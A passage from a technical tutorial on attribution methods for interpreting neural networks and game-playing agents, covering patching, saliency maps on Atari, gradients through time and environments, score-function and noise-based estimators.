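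Researchers compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching in eight language models, using 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the fully connected blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. That was an extreme case, and the improvement was smaller for attention outputs, which carry information between words. In a separate test on matching verbs to their subjects, relevance patching selected sparse autoencoder features about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps. The researchers measured how much of the model's performance remained when they replaced all other features with their means.

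Relevance patching would not fix the saturation example. Its rule for activation functions treats the rectifier's on-off state as fixed. The rectifier is off at *h* = 2, so the coefficient is 0, the same as the gradient. In a network made only of rectifiers and linear layers, relevance patching gives the same scores as attribution patching unless the analyst chooses a special rule for the linear layers. Many agents that process images have roughly this kind of network, so relevance patching may improve their attributions much less than it improved GPT-2 Large's.

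*Beyond Patching* proposes a method that needs no replacement values. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on 100 examples of a task, each in five paraphrases, and averages over the paraphrases to remove some of the noise. Within each group of similar components in a layer, it finds the directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size. It scores each component by its share of those directions and by how consistent the group's gradients are across examples.

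In GPT-2 Small, this ranking of attention heads was about as good as rankings from edge attribution. On the task of naming a recipient, its top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients did about as well as a random order. This result is a reason not to rank by raw gradient size, but it isn't evidence against attribution patching, which multiplies gradients with respect to activations by a specific change.

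### When the set of active features changes

Sparse autoencoders that keep only the *k* largest features create a further problem, because a small change can replace one active feature with another. Suppose *k* = 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, that feature drops from 3 to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9. The gradient, computed with the original selection fixed, predicts that the second feature falls to 2.8 and the third stays at 0.

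Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that setting one feature to zero in small language models changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of public autoencoders. Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change, so a prediction of no change scores 1. For one of these pairs, the ordinary gradient prediction had a median error of 0.739. Adding the predicted changes to all the scores and then selecting the top *k* again reduced the median error to 0.121.

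The error depended heavily on the size of the intervention. When Li lowered a feature by only 10%, the ordinary prediction's error was 0.017. An autoencoder that keeps every positive score had an error of only 0.075 even when Li set a feature to zero, because its features turn on and off gradually rather than abruptly.

Predicting the features better did not help predict the model's behaviour. Li put the predicted features back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agreed with the subject. The average error was 0.285 after selecting again, 0.146 for the ordinary prediction, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another near the cutoff, the autoencoder's output changes more than the model's activations do. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but the test held that part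 fixed. A feature that switches on after an intervention may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the model.

The missing part also matters for longer chains. Predicting features two layers later through the middle layer's autoencoder features gave errors of 0.884 or more, while a single derivative through both layers of the model gave an error of 0.053. Differentiating through the network itself is safer for distant features.

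Li also found that on a graphics processor, exactly recomputing 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, while the improved prediction took 10.3. Most game-playing agents are small, so an analyst should check whether an approximation saves time before using one.

All of these measurements come from language models, and most concern short texts where one particular word should come next, so an analyst can't use them to predict the error in an agent that plays games. Gradient attributions should be more accurate in a convolutional agent, which has fewer layers than GPT-2 Large and often lacks the rescaling step that disrupts gradients in that model. But rectifiers can make gradients exactly zero, and errors can build up when gradients pass through many timesteps. The analyst has to measure the agreement for each agent.

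### Heat maps of Atari agents

Researchers have tested attributions in game-playing agents mostly through saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games, Breakout and Amidar. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. In Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies.

The study used three kinds of map for each agent. A Jacobian map shows the gradient of the logits with respect to each pixel. A perturbation map shows how much the output changes after blurring a small region. An object map shows how much the output changes after covering an object with the background colour. Only the first kind uses gradients, so the study tests how people interpret heat maps more than it tests gradients.

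The perturbation map came from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues. They had found gradient maps hard to interpret over whole games, partly because following a gradient often leads to images that could not occur. From their own maps, they concluded that a Breakout agent abruptly enters a "tunneling mode", in which it keeps aiming the ball at one part of the wall to break through.

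Atrey and colleagues turned such explanations into predictions about what should happen when the game changes. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly. The game then renders the new frame itself, without blurs or patches that the agent never saw in training.

In Breakout, the saliency on a tunnel through the bricks weakened when researchers shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, also changed the pattern. If the bricks around a tunnel were salient because the agent aims at tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. The researchers concluded that the saliency depended on location. Their agent had no recurrent memory, unlike the one Greydanus and colleagues studied, so this does not refute the original claim. In this test they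 measured only the saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 timesteps for each change. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to what it was in the original game.

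The correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its table gives *p*-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those *p*-values match what 1,000 independent timesteps would give, but successive timesteps in a game are far from independent, so the *p*-values are little evidence of significance. The correlations are weak whether or not they are significant. The map correctly showed that the displayed score mattered, since changing it changed the agent's play, but it did not show how much each change would matter.

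The last test examined whether saliency depended on the player's distance from enemies in Amidar. Enemies near the player looked more salient, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for them. But for object maps, the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

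In perturbation maps of ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between distance and salience from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, only one still had a significant correlation, of −0.13. Most of the relationship may therefore have come from something else that varied with distance during play.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but not for explaining it. They recommend specifying in each claim which concept is salient, what the agent has learned to represent, and what behaviour results. Many explanations in the 46 claims they collected from other papers were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

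### Why labelled features are easier to test

Attributions to labelled internal features need less interpretation than heat maps. To explain behaviour from a heat map, an analyst has to guess which concept the bright pixels represent and how the agent uses it. A score for a saw feature predicts one number, such as how far the jump logit would fall if the feature were 0, and anyone with the network can check that prediction by setting the feature to 0.

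Heat maps also work better when the question is this specific. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames to show which action an expert agent would choose, then trained new agents to copy the expert. They gave control agents random hints instead. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by their play, but the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

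Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up saliency over labelled objects before interpreting it. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of saliency was on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% for A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks reduced the DQN and QR-DQN agents' rewards almost to zero and hardly affected the others. Changing the score display and the wall, where saliency was low, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

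In a similar test on a version of Pong with two balls, each group of agents interacted most with the ball that had received more saliency. The main findings held with gradients and two other saliency methods. These results are good evidence that attributions can predict which parts of the image an agent depends on, if the analyst defines the parts beforehand and then changes them.

The objects in these tests were parts of the input, but an internal feature can have the wrong label, such as a "saw" feature that really responds to ledges. To check the label, the analyst can use the test that Atrey and colleagues applied to tunnels, moving the saw without the ledge to see whether the feature's activation and score both follow the saw. Attribution to labelled features therefore makes a feature's influence easier to test, but the label and any claim about strategy need separate tests.

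### Checks that expose a bad score

The most direct check is to patch a sample of features and compare the effects with the scores. An analyst might patch 40 features with high scores, 30 with middling scores and 30 drawn at random from those with scores near zero. The last group is a check for saturation. If none of those 30 has an effect, then at 95% confidence no more than about 10% of the features with near-zero scores do.

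Comparing signs, ranks and sizes separately helps, since the scores may be good enough to choose candidates even if their sizes are wrong. The comparison should also cover each layer separately, because the scores may be accurate in one layer and useless in another. In a layer where the scores are poor, the analyst can patch every feature, or try integrated gradients and compare again.

To see which conclusions depend on the baseline, the analyst can compute the scores from zero, from the mean and from a paired frame without the saw. A change in a score is not necessarily an error, as the saturation example showed, but a change of sign is more worrying if both baselines are meant to represent the absence of a saw. The analyst should then find out which baseline is closer to what happens in play.

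Randomising the weights tests whether the scores depend on what the agent learned. For internal features, it is best to randomise only the layers after the feature, which removes the feature's learned effect on the output but keeps its activations and label. If the ranking stays nearly the same, it probably reflects how active the features are rather than how the agent uses them. Absolute scores may stay somewhat similar even for a good method, because features with large activations tend to get large scores with any weights. Signed scores, averaged over several random sets of weights, give a clearer comparison.

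Comparing the sum of a layer's scores with the actual difference in output shows when integration used too few steps, and it can also reveal saturation. In the saturation example, the attribution patching score is 0 but the actual difference is −1.

Scores can pass this check and still mislead. In the example with the saw and the enemy, the scores of 5 and −5 add up to 0, which is the difference in output between the two frames. But patching the saw feature to 0 in the frame with the saw leaves the output unchanged, even though the feature's score is not 0.

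## Causes that act through memory and the environment

The worked examples so far traced a feature's effect within one timestep. Tracing an effect over several timesteps requires following it through the hidden state and the environment.

### Backpropagation through time

A recurrent agent applies the same network at every timestep. An analyst can therefore treat several timesteps as one deeper network, made of copies that each pass a hidden state to the next, and run the backward pass through all of them. This is backpropagation through time. If *F*₂₀ is the jump logit at timestep 20, the chain rule gives

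$$\frac{\partial F_{20}}{\partial h_{17}} = \frac{\partial F_{20}}{\partial h_{20}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{20}}{\partial h_{19}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{19}}{\partial h_{18}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{18}}{\partial h_{17}} .$$

Long products like this tend to shrink or grow very fast, which researchers call vanishing and exploding gradients. Over 20 steps, the product would be about one millionth if every factor were 0.5 and about 3,300 if every factor were 1.5. Some recurrent networks reduce the problem with gates that control how much of the state carries over. *Leveraging Reward Gradients For Reinforcement Learning in Differentiable Physics Simulations* (2022) used such a network as its policy because gradients can become unstable even over rollouts of modest length.

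A gradient can also vanish even though the memory works perfectly. Suppose a neuron follows *h*ₜ₊₁ = tanh(3*h*ₜ). Once a saw has pushed it to about 0.995, it stays there, so it keeps a record of the saw indefinitely. Its derivative from one step to the next is only about 0.03, or 0.00003 over three steps. Yet setting the neuron to 0 erases the memory permanently, because tanh(0) = 0. This is the saturation problem again, compounded at each step, and integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 would again detect the effect.

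### The route outside the network

A backward pass on a recorded rollout treats the observations as constants, so it omits any influence that passes through the agent's actions and returns to the network in later observations.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let *h* be the hidden state, *s* a position that the agent observes, and *a* its action, with a prime for the next timestep:

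$$a = 2h, \qquad s' = s + 0.3a, \qquad h' = 0.5h + s'$$

Raising *h* by 1 raises *h*′ by 0.5 through memory. It also raises the action by 2, which moves the position by 0.6, and the agent then observes the new position. In full,

$$\frac{dh'}{dh} = \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{memory}} + \underbrace{2 \times 0.3 \times 1}_{\text{environment}} = 1.1 .$$

A gradient that stops at the environment gives 0.5, less than half the total. If the action moved the position the other way, so that *s*′ = *s* − 0.3*a*, the total would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the stopped gradient would have the wrong sign.

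The gap widens over more steps. Through memory alone, the effect of *h* after ten steps is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. With the environment included, it is about 220, because each action changes the position, which changes the hidden state and therefore the next action.

If *s* = 0, changing *h* from 1 to 0 lowers *h*′ by 1.1 when the environment keeps running, and by 0.5 when the analyst replays the recorded observation. The value of 1.1 is the right one for studying what the feature does to the agent's behaviour, but 0.5 is still right for the narrower question of what the hidden state stores.

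For an agent with no recurrent memory, the stopped gradient is zero for every earlier feature. It would have been zero for the maze agent that Déletang and colleagues trained without memory, even though the first floor tile determined where that agent walked and ended up.

Agents can come to rely on the environment in this way without anyone intending it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only the cells around them. With a shortest path marked on the floor, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. The marked path also shows the agent where to go, so this result alone is weak evidence of memory. But the researchers also report the effect when the path formed while the agent moved around.

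Rewinding the game and rerunning it with one change measures that change's total effect, but gradients are more practical for scoring thousands of features and timesteps. Gradients can include the environment in three ways.

### A learned simulator

The first approach is to run the backward pass through a learned simulator of the game. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues (2017) built such a simulator for Atari games, car racing and 3D mazes. Its core is an LSTM, a gated recurrent network, with a 1,024-dimensional state. At each step, the network combines this state with the latest action and frame to predict the next frame.

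During training, the simulator can receive either the real previous frame or its own prediction, but in use it has only its predictions. Chiappa and colleagues found that training on long runs of predictions made the simulator more accurate 100 steps ahead, but usually made the next few frames blurrier. The right balance for attribution depends on the question. A jump over a saw takes a few frames and depends on small objects, so sharp short-term predictions probably matter more for explaining it than accuracy 100 steps ahead.

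A simulator can predict frames accurately and still have the wrong gradients. Suppose the true rule is *s*′ = *s* + 0.3*a*, but in every recording the agent's action was exactly twice the position. The rule *s*′ = 1.6*s* then predicts the recordings equally well, but its derivative with respect to the action is 0 instead of 0.3. The gradients of a simulator that learned this rule would miss the action's entire effect through the environment. If the training data includes random actions, the two rules make different predictions. Chiappa and colleagues used Atari recordings from an agent that acted at random 20% of the time. They also had people play inside the simulator, which tests it on actions that the recorded agent would not have chosen.

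### The draft on CoinRun

*Saliency as causality* builds on this work to study a recurrent agent that plays CoinRun. Its generative model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each sequence of play into a short vector, with some random noise, and rebuilds the sequence from that vector. The decoder, which rebuilds the sequence, contains two networks connected in a loop. One is the trained agent, whose weights stay fixed, and the other is an LSTM with 1,024 units that learns to simulate the game. The agent chooses an action based on the simulator's current image, and the simulator uses that action to produce the next image.

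Because the agent's weights are fixed, training can only change the simulated environment. The researchers checked that the simulator was separate from the agent by replacing the trained agent with an untrained one, and then with a rule of always jumping to the right. The game's behaviour stayed roughly realistic in both cases. A simulator that had learned the agent's habits instead of the effects of its actions would probably have failed this test.

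The researchers can also use the loop to search for informative sequences, by following gradients back to the short vector and adjusting it until the sequence has a chosen property. Adjusting the pixels directly could produce images that never occur in the game, which would destroy any information the agent had stored in its surroundings. Slides from the same project by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, list properties such as high or low value, value that rises between the first and second half of the sequence, a given series of actions, and strong activation of one hidden neuron.

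Since single neurons were hard to interpret, the researchers next took a correlational approach. They used principal component analysis to find directions in the hidden state, then generated sequences that strongly activated each direction. According to the draft, these sequences looked more meaningful than those for single neurons, but the text has only "XYZ" where the labels should be. It also once calls the directions "ICs", which usually means independent components, the product of a different method.

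The researchers then use gradients to connect the candidate directions to behaviour. In the example with a jump at timestep 20, they compute the gradient of the action with respect to the earlier images and hidden states, and measure how closely the hidden-state gradient aligns with each direction. Just before timestep 20, the saw's pixels and the hidden-state direction for saws both contribute to the jump.

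The draft also proposes a way to explain a whole behaviour instead of a single action. The researchers would average the simulator's activations and the agent's logits over many examples of a behaviour, such as jumping onto an island in a chasm. They would then differentiate a measure of how closely a new sequence matches this average. The draft's text for the island example is missing.

Finally, whenever the agent's network would have moved the hidden state in the saw direction, the researchers moved it in the box direction instead. Boxes are safe to land on and saws are not, so an agent that used these directions to tell them apart should land on saws after this change. The draft reports that it did so "much more often".

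A second swap is harder to interpret. The researchers replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm, and report more deaths in chasms. They attribute this to the agent expecting to land on an island, but that explanation fits the opposite replacement, in which an agent facing a plain chasm has the hidden state for one containing an island. The two directions may be reversed in the paper's text.

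The draft gives no numbers for either swap, only placeholders for the share of deaths by saw, landings on boxes and deaths in chasms, with and without the swap. It also does not compare these swaps with swaps of unrelated directions. The draft therefore describes a method, and its claims about the saw direction are not yet backed by reported measurements.

### What the simulator leaves out

The researchers made the simulator's task easier by giving every level a black background. Even so, the simulated game sometimes continued after the figure reached the coin, when the level should have ended. A gradient computed near the coin could then measure effects on events that can't happen in the real game. CaveFlyer has more complicated dynamics and looked too hard for a simulator of this size, although the researchers did not finish training one for it. They expect newer network designs to do better.

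Discrete actions cause a different problem because a very small change in the jump logit usually doesn't change whether the figure jumps, so nothing that happens next changes either. The draft mentions passing gradients through the choice of action but doesn't explain how. A common method uses the chosen action in the forward pass and the action's probability in the backward pass. If the jump probability is 0.73, its derivative with respect to the jump logit is 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.20, so a rise of 0.1 in the logit counts as an extra 0.02 of a jump. The simulator was not trained on fractions of a jump, and its response to one may have little to do with the difference between jumping and walking.

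The draft's simulations also follow only the agent's most likely action at each step. If that action has probability 0.6 at each of ten decisions, the agent takes it all ten times in only 0.6% of rollouts. A feature that lowers the chance of jumping from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change such a simulation, because jumping would still be the most likely action, but the real agent would fail to jump four times as often.

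To check a few large scores, the analyst can rewind the real game to the relevant timestep, change the feature slightly, and compare the later logits with the simulator's prediction for as long as the actions stay the same.

### An environment built to be differentiable

The second approach, suggested in *Saliency as causality*, is to study agents trained in environments whose code is already differentiable, as in some physics packages. This avoids learning a simulator, and the gradients are exact for the agent's training environment. Most research on these gradients has used them to train policies, but the difficulties with them would also affect attribution.

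Exact gradients can explode. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) differentiated through a simulated walking robot called Ant. The loss changed smoothly with the policy's weights over a few steps, but became extremely sensitive to them over more steps. Averaging over the policy's random actions made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Contacts between objects are a typical source of this sensitivity, so the gradients may be least reliable at the moments an analyst most wants to explain.

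Stopping some of the gradients keeps the rest at a manageable size but changes what they measure. *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics* (2024) sends gradients back only through the physics, not the controlling network, because physical quantities usually change slowly. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) concludes that the error from cutting gradients between steps grows with the square of the number of steps, while the full gradients explode in chaotic systems. Attribution may work better with the full gradient over a short window, such as the five timesteps before a jump.

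Gradients can also miss an effect when the environment changes suddenly. Suppose a jump clears a saw if its strength *θ* plus random noise *w* is at least 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At *θ* = 0, the figure survives half the time, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.40 per unit of *θ*. But each attempt has an outcome of either 1 or 0, which a tiny change in strength doesn't alter. The gradient is therefore 0 in every attempt, so the average is also 0, and it looks completely reliable because it has no variance. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to show that the average of exact gradients can be wrong.

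Many simulators replace such a step with a steep ramp. If the ramp is 0.01 wide, its slope is 100, and only about 0.4% of attempts land on it. In 100 attempts, there is a 67% chance that none land on the ramp and the estimate is still 0. If one attempt lands on it, the estimate is 1, more than twice the true value. The estimate is now correct when averaged over many batches, but a single batch of 100 attempts would usually give a false zero.

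### The score-function estimator

The third approach uses the agent's random actions instead of differentiating the environment. Let δ be a small amount added to a feature, *R* the total reward or any other outcome of a rollout, and π the probability of the action that the agent took. The effect of δ on the average outcome is

$$\frac{d}{d\delta}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\partial \delta}\right].$$

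The average outcome is the sum, over all possible rollouts τ, of each rollout's probability *p*(τ) times its outcome. Changing δ changes only the probabilities. The derivative of *p* equals *p* times the derivative of log *p*, which gives an average over rollouts again. The probability of a rollout is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

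$$\log p(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) + \text{terms for the environment}$$

Once the actions are given, the environment's terms do not depend on δ, because the environment responds to actions and not to activations. Only the agent's terms therefore contribute to the derivative.

Suppose the agent makes a single decision, jumps with probability 0.5, and survives only if it jumps. *R* is 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies, and δ raises the jump logit. The derivative of log π is 0.5 when the agent jumps and −0.5 when it walks, so the average estimate is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25. This matches the true effect of 0.5 × 0.5, even though survival changes abruptly between walking and jumping.

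In a recurrent agent, δ also changes later action probabilities through the hidden state. The analyst includes this effect by backpropagating through time while holding the recorded observations and actions fixed. If the outcome is an internal feature, the analyst must also add its direct derivative with respect to δ. In the earlier example with *h* and *s*, suppose the action is 2*h* plus random noise. The score-function term then averages 0.6, which is the effect through the environment, and the direct derivative adds the 0.5 through memory.

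The weakness of this method is noise. Suppose δ raises the jump logit at 100 timesteps, each with a jump probability of 0.5, but only one of those decisions affects survival. The other 99 add random values to the sum without changing its average. If only the one decision were included, 100 rollouts would reduce the standard error to 0.025, a tenth of the effect. Reaching the same standard error with all 100 decisions takes about 20,000 rollouts.

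Subtracting a constant from *R* leaves the average unchanged, because the derivatives of log π average zero. Subtracting the mean outcome, 0.5, cuts the number of rollouts needed here to about 9,900. Replacing *R* at each step with the advantage would help more. The advantage is how much better the chosen action was than the agent's average from that state. It is zero for the 99 irrelevant decisions, so they would add no noise if the advantages were known exactly. The agent's value function gives an estimate of the advantage, but errors in that estimate can bias the result.

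The agent also has to choose its actions at random, because this estimator needs variation in those actions and gets none if the agent always takes the most likely one. An agent that jumps 99.9% of the time is nearly as difficult, since most sets of 100 rollouts would contain no case of it walking into the saw.

When the environment is differentiable, an analyst can combine the score-function estimate with the gradient through the environment, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. If their variances are 4 and 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined variance is 0.8, provided the two are uncorrelated. This weighting fails in the sudden-step example, where the gradient through the environment is wrong but has no variance, so it would get all the weight. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better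 Policy Gradients?*, therefore test for sudden changes and use only the score-function estimate where they find them. But on standard robotics tasks, weighting by variance at each timestep worked well without the test, and they conclude that noise was a bigger obstacle there than false zeros. They were training policies, so it is not known whether the same holds for scoring features.

### Integrated Policy Gradient

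Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, applied this idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Each token, or piece of text, the model writes is an action, and the text so far is the observation. The environment only adds the chosen token to the text, but gradients can't pass through the choice of token, and the correctness of the final answer isn't differentiable either.

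Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, is an instance of the score-function estimator, with the advantage in place of *R* and an added path integral. With a baseline of zero, the score of component *i* is

$$\sum_t h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[A_t \, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t;\, \alpha \mathbf{h}_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right] d\alpha ,$$

where *x*ₜ is the text so far and *A*ₜ the advantage. The program approximates the integral with ten points. To estimate the advantage, it samples a group of three or five answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of five answers are correct, the correct ones get about 1.22 and the others −0.82.

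If the method were adapted to a recurrent agent playing a game, it would miss the effects that earlier activations have through memory, because the formula differentiates each token's probability only with respect to activations at the same step. The proof that the scores add up to the change in expected reward assumes new samples at every point on the path, but the practical formula appears to use one group of answers for all points.

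To test the scores, the researchers set the highest-scoring sparse autoencoder features to zero in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. This reduced accuracy on 500 problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features reduced it only to 59.8%. The model's score on a set of general instructions fell from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than with random features. This is good evidence that the selected features matter for solving the problems.

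Amplifying components had smaller effects. Scaling up the highest-scoring neurons raised accuracy on the 500 problems to 65.8%, compared with 63.2% for random neurons. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 33.3%, compared with 26.8% for random neurons. On a 30-question competition exam, accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, but that is only three more correct answers, and scaling up random neurons added two.

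Li and colleagues also compared their ranking with a direct test, in which they zeroed random groups of neurons and used the groups whose removal reduced accuracy most as a reference set. About 30% of their top-ranked neurons were in this set, which is far more than the 9% for ordinary integrated gradients or the 6% for a random choice, but still a minority.

Ordinary integrated gradients held the sampled text fixed and explained the probability of the answer tokens. Comparing it with Integrated Policy Gradient is therefore similar to comparing gradients that stop at the environment with gradients that include it. Amplifying the neurons chosen by ordinary integrated gradients gave 64.4% accuracy on the 500 problems, against 65.8% for Integrated Policy Gradient. Some of the difference may come from the choice of output, since only Integrated Policy Gradient used the correctness of the answer.

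The path integral seems to add little. Without it, the same method reached 64.6%, a difference of 1.2 points, or about six problems. Li and colleagues warn that scores based on ten questions or fewer are noisy. However, amplification on another set of problems gave 83.2% with either 10 or 20 questions and about 83.5% with 50 or more.

The outcome can be something other than correctness. When the researchers rewarded length instead, they found neurons that gradually shortened a model's answers as the neurons were scaled up. For a CoinRun agent, the outcome could be whether a saw kills the figure, which would give every feature a score for its effect on that kind of failure. All the published tests are on language models, where nothing unexpected happens in the environment. In a game, random enemies and levels would add noise that these tests did not include.

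## Causal estimates from random perturbations

The score-function estimator relies on randomness in the agent's own choice of actions. An analyst can also supply the randomness, by adding noise to a feature and measuring how the output varies with the noise. The result is a covariance, like those from recorded rollouts, but confounding can't distort it, because the noise comes from a random number generator and nothing in the game or the network influences it.

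In the earlier example of two features that respond to the same hazard, only *f*₁ fed the jump logit, yet regressing the logit on *f*₂ gave a slope of 1.6. If the analyst adds noise ε to *f*₂ and regresses the logit on ε, the slope is 0, apart from sampling error. Adding the noise to *f*₁ instead gives the correct slope of 2. The regression has to use the noise alone, because the noisy value *f*₂ + ε still varies with the hazard. If the noise has a variance of 1, regressing the logit on *f*₂ + ε gives a slope of 2/2.25 ≈ 0.89.

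### Why the slope is an average gradient

Let *g*(ε) be the output *y* when the analyst adds ε to a feature, and let ε follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance σ² and density *p*. The derivative of this density is *p*′(ε) = −(ε/σ²) *p*(ε). Integrating by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g'(\varepsilon)] = \int g'(\varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = -\int g(\varepsilon)\, p'(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \varepsilon\, g(\varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, y)}{\sigma^2}.$$

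The boundary term vanishes because the density falls to zero faster than any ordinary output grows, and the last step holds because ε has a mean of 0. This result is Stein's lemma. The left side is the gradient averaged over the noise. The right side is the slope from regressing *y* on ε, which can be computed without derivatives.

In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) used the multivariate version of the lemma to compare SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, with a variant of LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for such copies. With enough samples, the two methods give the same scores.

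In the saturation example, *y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *h*) and *h* = 2, so the plain gradient is 0. With σ = 1, the gradient is 1 when the noise takes *h* below 1, which happens in about 16% of samples, and 0 otherwise. The averaged gradient is about 0.16, so the feature no longer looks irrelevant. But with σ = 0.1, the noise would have to be ten standard deviations below its mean to take *h* below 1, so the estimate would in practice be 0 again.

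The estimate of 0.16 is also a poor guide to the effect of removing the feature. Extrapolating from it predicts a fall of 0.32 when *h* goes from 2 to 0, but the real fall is 1. Adding noise doesn't help with the curve *y* = 4*h*(1 − *h*), where the gradient of −3.2 at *h* = 0.9 had the wrong sign for predicting removal. The gradient of this curve changes at a constant rate, so the effects of noise above and below 0.9 cancel, and the average gradient is −3.2 for every σ.

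### How much noise, and how many samples

If *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals, the part of the output that the regression leaves unexplained, then *N* samples give the slope a standard error of about

$$\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{N}} .$$

With *s* = 1, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, this is 1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.1. With σ = 1, 100 samples would give the same precision if the residuals stayed the same size.

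For one feature and one logit in a single frame, the network's output is an exact function of the noise, so it is simpler to set the feature to a few chosen values. Residuals become a problem when the outcome depends on random events in the game or when the analyst perturbs many features at once. Suppose an analyst adds independent noise with σ = 0.1 to 100 features that each have a gradient of 1. For any one feature, the other 99 add 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 to the variance of the output, so the residuals have a standard deviation of about 1 and the analyst needs the 10,000 samples. Regressing on all 100 noise values together removes these contributions. In a perfectly linear network, 101 samples would then recover every gradient exactly.

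Agarwal and colleagues also derived how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for averaging gradients, and slightly faster than the number of inputs for the regression. Averaging gradients also converged faster in their experiments. The regression can converge faster when the gradient is much noisier than the output. For *y* = *h* + 0.05 sin(100*h*), averaging ten gradients at random points gives a typical error of about 1.1, while a regression on ten outputs with σ = 0.1 gives about 0.13, because the ripples are steep but hardly change the output.

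A large σ can also produce states that never occur in play. In the saturation example, σ = 1 makes *h* negative in 2.3% of samples, although a feature that follows a rectifier cannot be negative.

### When to use noise instead of backpropagation

If the path from a feature to the output is smooth and differentiable, backpropagation is usually the better choice, because one backward pass scores every feature. Noise is more useful when the path runs through ordinary game code that can't be differentiated. The analyst can perturb a feature at timestep 17, let the game run on, and record whether the figure dies 30 steps later. Over many runs, the slope of deaths against the perturbation includes the feature's effects through the network, the memory and the environment.

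Noise can also be used to estimate effects when the output changes suddenly. In the earlier example of a jump that either clears a saw or fails, the average gradient was 0, but the true effect was about 0.40, and so is the covariance between the noise and survival. The derivation of Stein's lemma above doesn't cover sudden steps, but the covariance divided by σ² still equals the slope of the average outcome.

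Onoda and colleagues split an estimator's mean squared error into squared bias and variance. Here, the gradient has no variance but a bias of −0.40, so its mean squared error stays at 0.16 however many attempts the analyst records. A regression on 100 attempts has almost no bias and a standard error of about 0.03, so its mean squared error is about 0.001.

Suh and colleagues suggest using gradients far from sudden changes and noise close to them. For a CoinRun agent, that could mean using gradients while the character runs across flat ground and noise when it is near a saw.

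### A simplified causal model of a policy

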